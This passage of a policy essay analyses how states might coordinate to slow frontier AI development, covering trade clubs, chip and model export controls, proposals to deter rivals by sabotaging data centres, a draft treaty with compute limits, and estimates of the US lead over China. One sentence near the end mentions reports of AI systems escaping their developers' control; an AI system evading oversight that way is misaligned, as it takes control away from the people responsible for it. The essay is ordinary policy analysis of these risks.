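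An AI club would have a harder task because a country that stays out of the agreement might win the race, and its chances improve when the members slow down. A country that kept making the old chemicals gained only a shrinking market, and its factories could switch to substitutes. If the country in the example also had a 20 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 in the AI race, the club would need a tariff of at least 12.5 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent.

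A club also has to decide whom to invite. Amodei would begin with companies and governments in democratic countries. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as he says, governance has to extend beyond one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a central role in setting standards for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. This might make the rules more acceptable to outsiders, but negotiations among nearly 200 states could easily take longer than the race. A smaller club could start sooner and publish terms on which anyone, including China, could join later.

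### Denying chips, cloud services and models

Members can also withhold what a holdout needs. In 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, including those made by Taiwan's TSMC, the leading manufacturer. TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, so these countries have unusual power over the chip supply. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the early restrictions were weak, and China still obtained many chips through legal loopholes and smuggling.

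Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. Liang has said that, because of the restrictions, Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. He has a reason to stress the harm, since his company would benefit if the restrictions were lifted, but Anthropic also benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

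Chip controls achieve little if a holdout can rent the same chips from a cloud company abroad. Controls on models have a similar gap, because a developer can get access through a foreign subsidiary. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by entities in China and other restricted regions from using its models, wherever those companies were located. One purpose of such bans is to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

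Denial can easily be too broad. In June 2026 the American Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order treats allies the same as rivals and removes a benefit that might have persuaded other countries to join an agreement.

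Denial can also slow a holdout without giving it a reason to sign. In Anthropic's account of two possible futures for 2028, the United States is most likely to succeed in safety talks with China after it has tightened export controls and defended its lead. A strong position does help in negotiations, but if China expects the controls to remain whatever it does, it can't get them lifted by agreeing to slow down, and it has a good reason to build its own chip industry.

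In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries. The threat can work only if China believes that the United States will carry it out, and will stop throttling once there is a deal. But allies who expect Washington to trade away export controls will be less willing to enforce them at their own companies' expense.

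### Threats of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a much more forceful kind of deterrence. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence, covertly if possible and by attacking data centres as a last resort. Since both sides can expect this, neither can safely try to dominate the other. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

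Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that something like this standoff already exists, and that states should make it more stable. Governments could tell each other which projects would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection that nobody has to act on a guess.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that states may not be able to see what their rivals are doing. A nuclear missile launch is obvious, but an important advance in AI may be a few lines of code. False alarms would also be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that one large project in ten is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies notice 90 per cent of these but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A third of their alarms would be false. If only one project in fifty were a bid for dominance, nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false.

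Hendrycks and Adam Khoja responded to such criticisms by arguing that deterrence does not need perfect information and that large AI projects are hard to hide from foreign intelligence agencies. The second claim is plausible for a project with thousands of employees and enormous data centres, but less so for one that has automated most of its research.

Sabotage could also start a war. A nuclear power might regard an attack on its most important industry as an attack on the country. Defenders of the proposal answer that states could begin with mild, deniable measures, and that an unrestrained race could lead to war too. But mild measures may cause only short delays, so a state might have to repeat them. If each attempt carried a 5 per cent risk of serious escalation, ten attempts would carry a combined risk of about 40 per cent.

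The threat also needs a clear red line, which is hard to draw because AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at AI research that runs without people, since that could produce a sudden leap. But Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, describes self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities", many of them already routine. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a project had crossed the line, and each would have an incentive to draw it just beyond its own work.

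The proposal is relevant mainly to rival states with large, visible projects. Sabotage cannot retrieve a published model or stop a small project that rivals haven't found. Even among great powers, the danger of sabotage is more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a permanent arrangement, because an agreement with inspectors would give both sides better information and safer ways to respond.

### A treaty with powers over outsiders

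The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 combines a club, denial and the threat of force. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The main limits are:

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
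| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that would bring superintelligence closer or undermine verification | Controlled or banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released with open weights in January 2025, used about four times as much training compute as the treaty would allow. Members could keep running existing models, so people would not lose today's AI services.

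Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for such chips, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in less than seven months. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, and its members could not ignore outsiders, whose discoveries would make every hidden chip more dangerous.

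Only treaty members could own or operate large groups of AI chips, or the factories that make them. A country that wanted to keep its data centres would have to join and admit inspectors. The treaty encourages but does not require members to watch for dangerous projects in other countries, and it offers asylum to people who report such projects.

If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber operations to seizing or destroying the hardware. The member would have to act in proportion to the threat and explain publicly what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's council reviews each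 action.

A member may leave after giving twelve months' notice, but must surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. After leaving, it faces the same threat of force as any other outsider.

The draft's legal basis for using force against a non-signatory is weak. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, even if it may be more dangerous than one. The members can promise not to retaliate against one another, but that promise does not bind the country they attack. In an emergency, a single member can also decide for itself that the evidence is good enough, because the council reviews it only later. Requiring both the United States and China to consent before any use of force would be safer, though it would let either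 protect a friendly holdout.

Scher and colleagues argue that the explicit threat makes deterrence clearer and lets the treaty limit what members do. They concede that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. A determined holdout with nuclear weapons might likewise keep developing AI despite sanctions.

They also assume that the United States and China would lead the coalition together. If both joined, most other countries would probably follow, because the two could offer and threaten more than anyone else. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the most important potential holdout is China or, from China's point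 of view, the United States.

### What to do about China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei describes levels of possible agreement with China, from bans on narrow uses of AI to a speed limit on AI self-improvement. The lower levels are easier because each side gives up little. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A speed limit would cover the research that each country most wants to do, and compliance would be much harder to check.

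In November 2026, Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. He would keep export controls on China during any negotiations. In early December he was slightly more open to a halt, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He said a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but questioned whether it could last.

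Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research first, as soon as possible, and then try very hard to negotiate with China. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If China seemed determined to race no matter what it was offered, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, while looking for ways to slow China down.

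An early pause would be a costly signal that the United States was willing to do what was under negotiation. But if its lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States would have only that long to decide whether China was negotiating in earnest or just catching up. China could exploit this by prolonging the talks. It would gain less from doing so if the pause had a published end date and the United States extended it only if China began to slow down too.

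Much of the disagreement is about facts: how large and lasting the American lead is, how much time safety research needs, and what China would accept.

### How large is the lead, and will it last?

Bauschard reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with China's Communist Party. If the United States is six months ahead of China and both otherwise advance at the same speed, the United States can stop for six months or work at half speed for twelve before China catches up.

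Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks this is the wrong way to measure the lead. If more computing power makes the United States faster as well as further ahead, the country can slow to China's speed without losing any of its lead. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. On these estimates, research speed would rise with roughly the square root of computing power, because adding researchers and experiments brings diminishing returns.

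He estimates that the United States as a whole has about nine times China's computing power. If China used half of its total for research, one American company could match that with about a twentieth of the American total. The United States would then have 17 times as much left as China for running AI systems in the economy and the armed forces. If three American companies each matched the Chinese effort, it would still have 15 times as much left.

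Other estimates of the advantage are smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total computing capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025, and noted that the gap in computing power was wider than the gap in chip numbers.

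| Source | American advantage | Share of American resources that would equal all of China's |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack | About 9 to 1 in computing power | 11 per cent |
| RAND | 6.4 to 1 in computing power | 16 per cent |
| CSIS | 3.1 to 1 in number of chips | 32 per cent |

Even the lowest figure would allow a considerable slowdown. Parrack adds that slowing down may delay progress less than it seems to, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Slower progress would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could take much of the lead overnight.

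One of the three objections he considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. By his figures, pooling would not be enough for China to overtake them. If four companies divided the American total equally, each would still have 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project and could do research about 1.5 times as fast.

The objection that export controls might fail is more serious, especially for a long slowdown. If China's computing power doubled every year relative to America's, a nine-to-one American advantage would disappear in a little over three years. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the advantage will last because China cannot easily replace TSMC and its suppliers. That argument is good for the next year or two but weakens the longer the slowdown has to last.

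Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. It could plan to speed up again whenever Chinese models came too close, but that would require knowing about models China had not released. If self-improvement was under way, a Chinese project might also pull ahead before American companies could return to full speed. The United States would therefore need to keep a larger margin than the calculated one.

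Parrack's argument is also puzzling because if American research is nearly twice as fast, the lead should be growing, yet he accepts that it is only a few months. This may be partly because Chinese developers copy American discoveries, which is easier than making them. In that case, an American slowdown would also slow China, since there would be less to copy. However, nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would advance on their own.

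### How much time does safety need?

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects safety to take many years. If Amodei is right, the United States might gain enough time from its lead and computing power alone, though an agreement with China would still help. If Lifland is right, no plausible lead is large enough, and the United States needs China's cooperation however strong its position is.

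No one can reliably settle this, because researchers do not know which safety problems will appear in systems that nobody has built. But that uncertainty is a reason to try negotiating early. If one year turns out to be enough, the United States will have put some diplomatic effort into an agreement it did not need. If ten years are necessary and it has not tried to negotiate, it may have neither a lead nor an agreement. The case for negotiating is therefore stronger than the case for Lifland's immediate pause, which would use up part of the lead before anyone knew China's answer.

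### What might China accept?

Chinese leaders have at least said they want rules. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can safely accelerate without good brakes. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. These statements don't commit China to anything. But Li's warning suggests that Beijing would value an offer of access and would dislike a deal that preserved American dominance.

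China may also want something different from the race. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers are taking a different approach, although DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving AGI. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* interprets China's strategy as accepting models one or two years behind and trying to win by using AI in robots, factories and weapons. It adds that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence.

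If that is true, a deal is easier in one respect, because a government that does not expect superintelligence gives up little by promising not to build it and so should ask for little in return. But such a government also sees little danger in the technology and has no strong reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. American officials might make more progress by first sharing evidence about the danger, such as reports on AI systems that have escaped their developers' control.

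Some American researchers saw an opportunity for this in the autumn of 2026. Before the two governments' September dialogue, the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss the loss of control over AI and begin talking about how to moderate AI's speed, though it did not expect a treaty. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them. This preparation commits neither side to slow down, so it is a sensible place to start even for governments that doubt each other's intentions.

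Critics of the race think American rhetoric makes agreement less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything, which it says partly led to the export controls. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI models would become military domination. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it had little time left to act. Citing a report by FP Analytics, he notes that China might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects.

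In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter mentions a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. As the writer acknowledges, the study was about public opinion, and governments often negotiate with countries they insult. Harsh language may still make it harder for leaders on both sides to defend a compromise at home.

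Even an exaggerated fear of a rival's AGI can keep a state racing, so a deal has to address what each side thinks it would lose if the other cheated. This is true even though the critics are right that a lead in AI does not automatically bring victory.

### How many holdouts can an agreement tolerate?

An agreement can survive some holdouts, but each holdout gives members another reason to leave. Suppose the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A member gets 3 if the agreement holds and nobody overtakes it, 0 if a holdout overtakes it, and 2 if it leaves, because the agreement then collapses and everyone races. The member should stay only if the chance that no holdout overtakes it is at least two thirds.

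If each of *h* holdouts has an independent chance *q* of overtaking the members, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *q*)*ʰ*. In the earlier assurance game, holding back together was worth 10 and racing together only 1, so members would stay even if that chance was as low as 10 per cent:

| Chance that each holdout overtakes | Most holdouts tolerated, prisoner's dilemma payoffs | Most holdouts tolerated, assurance game payoffs |
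|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 7 | 44 |
| 10 per cent | 3 | 21 |
| 20 per cent | 1 | 10 |
| 40 per cent | 0 | 4 |

The abilities of the holdouts matter more than their number. An agreement between the United States and China could probably survive without dozens of countries that have few chips, but China's absence alone might end an agreement among dozens of countries. Members who think racing is very dangerous also tolerate many more holdouts, because leaving would restart the race they fear.

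The holdouts' chances are not really independent, because if one of them publishes a powerful model, all the others become more dangerous at once. The risk of tolerating several holdouts is therefore higher than the table shows. Persuading a leading publisher of open weights to keep its best models private may reduce that risk more than recruiting several small states.

Members can also differ in how many holdouts they will accept, so one departure may cause others. Suppose five countries have agreed to slow down and a sixth stays out. The most nervous member will not accept any holdouts, so it leaves, which makes two. The next member would accept one holdout but not two, so it leaves as well, and so on until nobody remains. If the most nervous member had accepted one holdout, all five would have stayed. The others might therefore do better to reassure that member, perhaps with more inspections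 or a larger share of the benefits, than to spend the same effort on the holdout.

An agreement could also adjust its limits to the progress of holdouts, so that members do not have to choose between obeying and leaving. For example, it could let members advance just fast enough to stay a year ahead of the most advanced holdout. They would be less likely to be overtaken, and the holdout would gain less by racing because it could not expect to catch up. But the holdout's pace would then limit how slowly members could go, so they would still need inducements or denial to slow it down.
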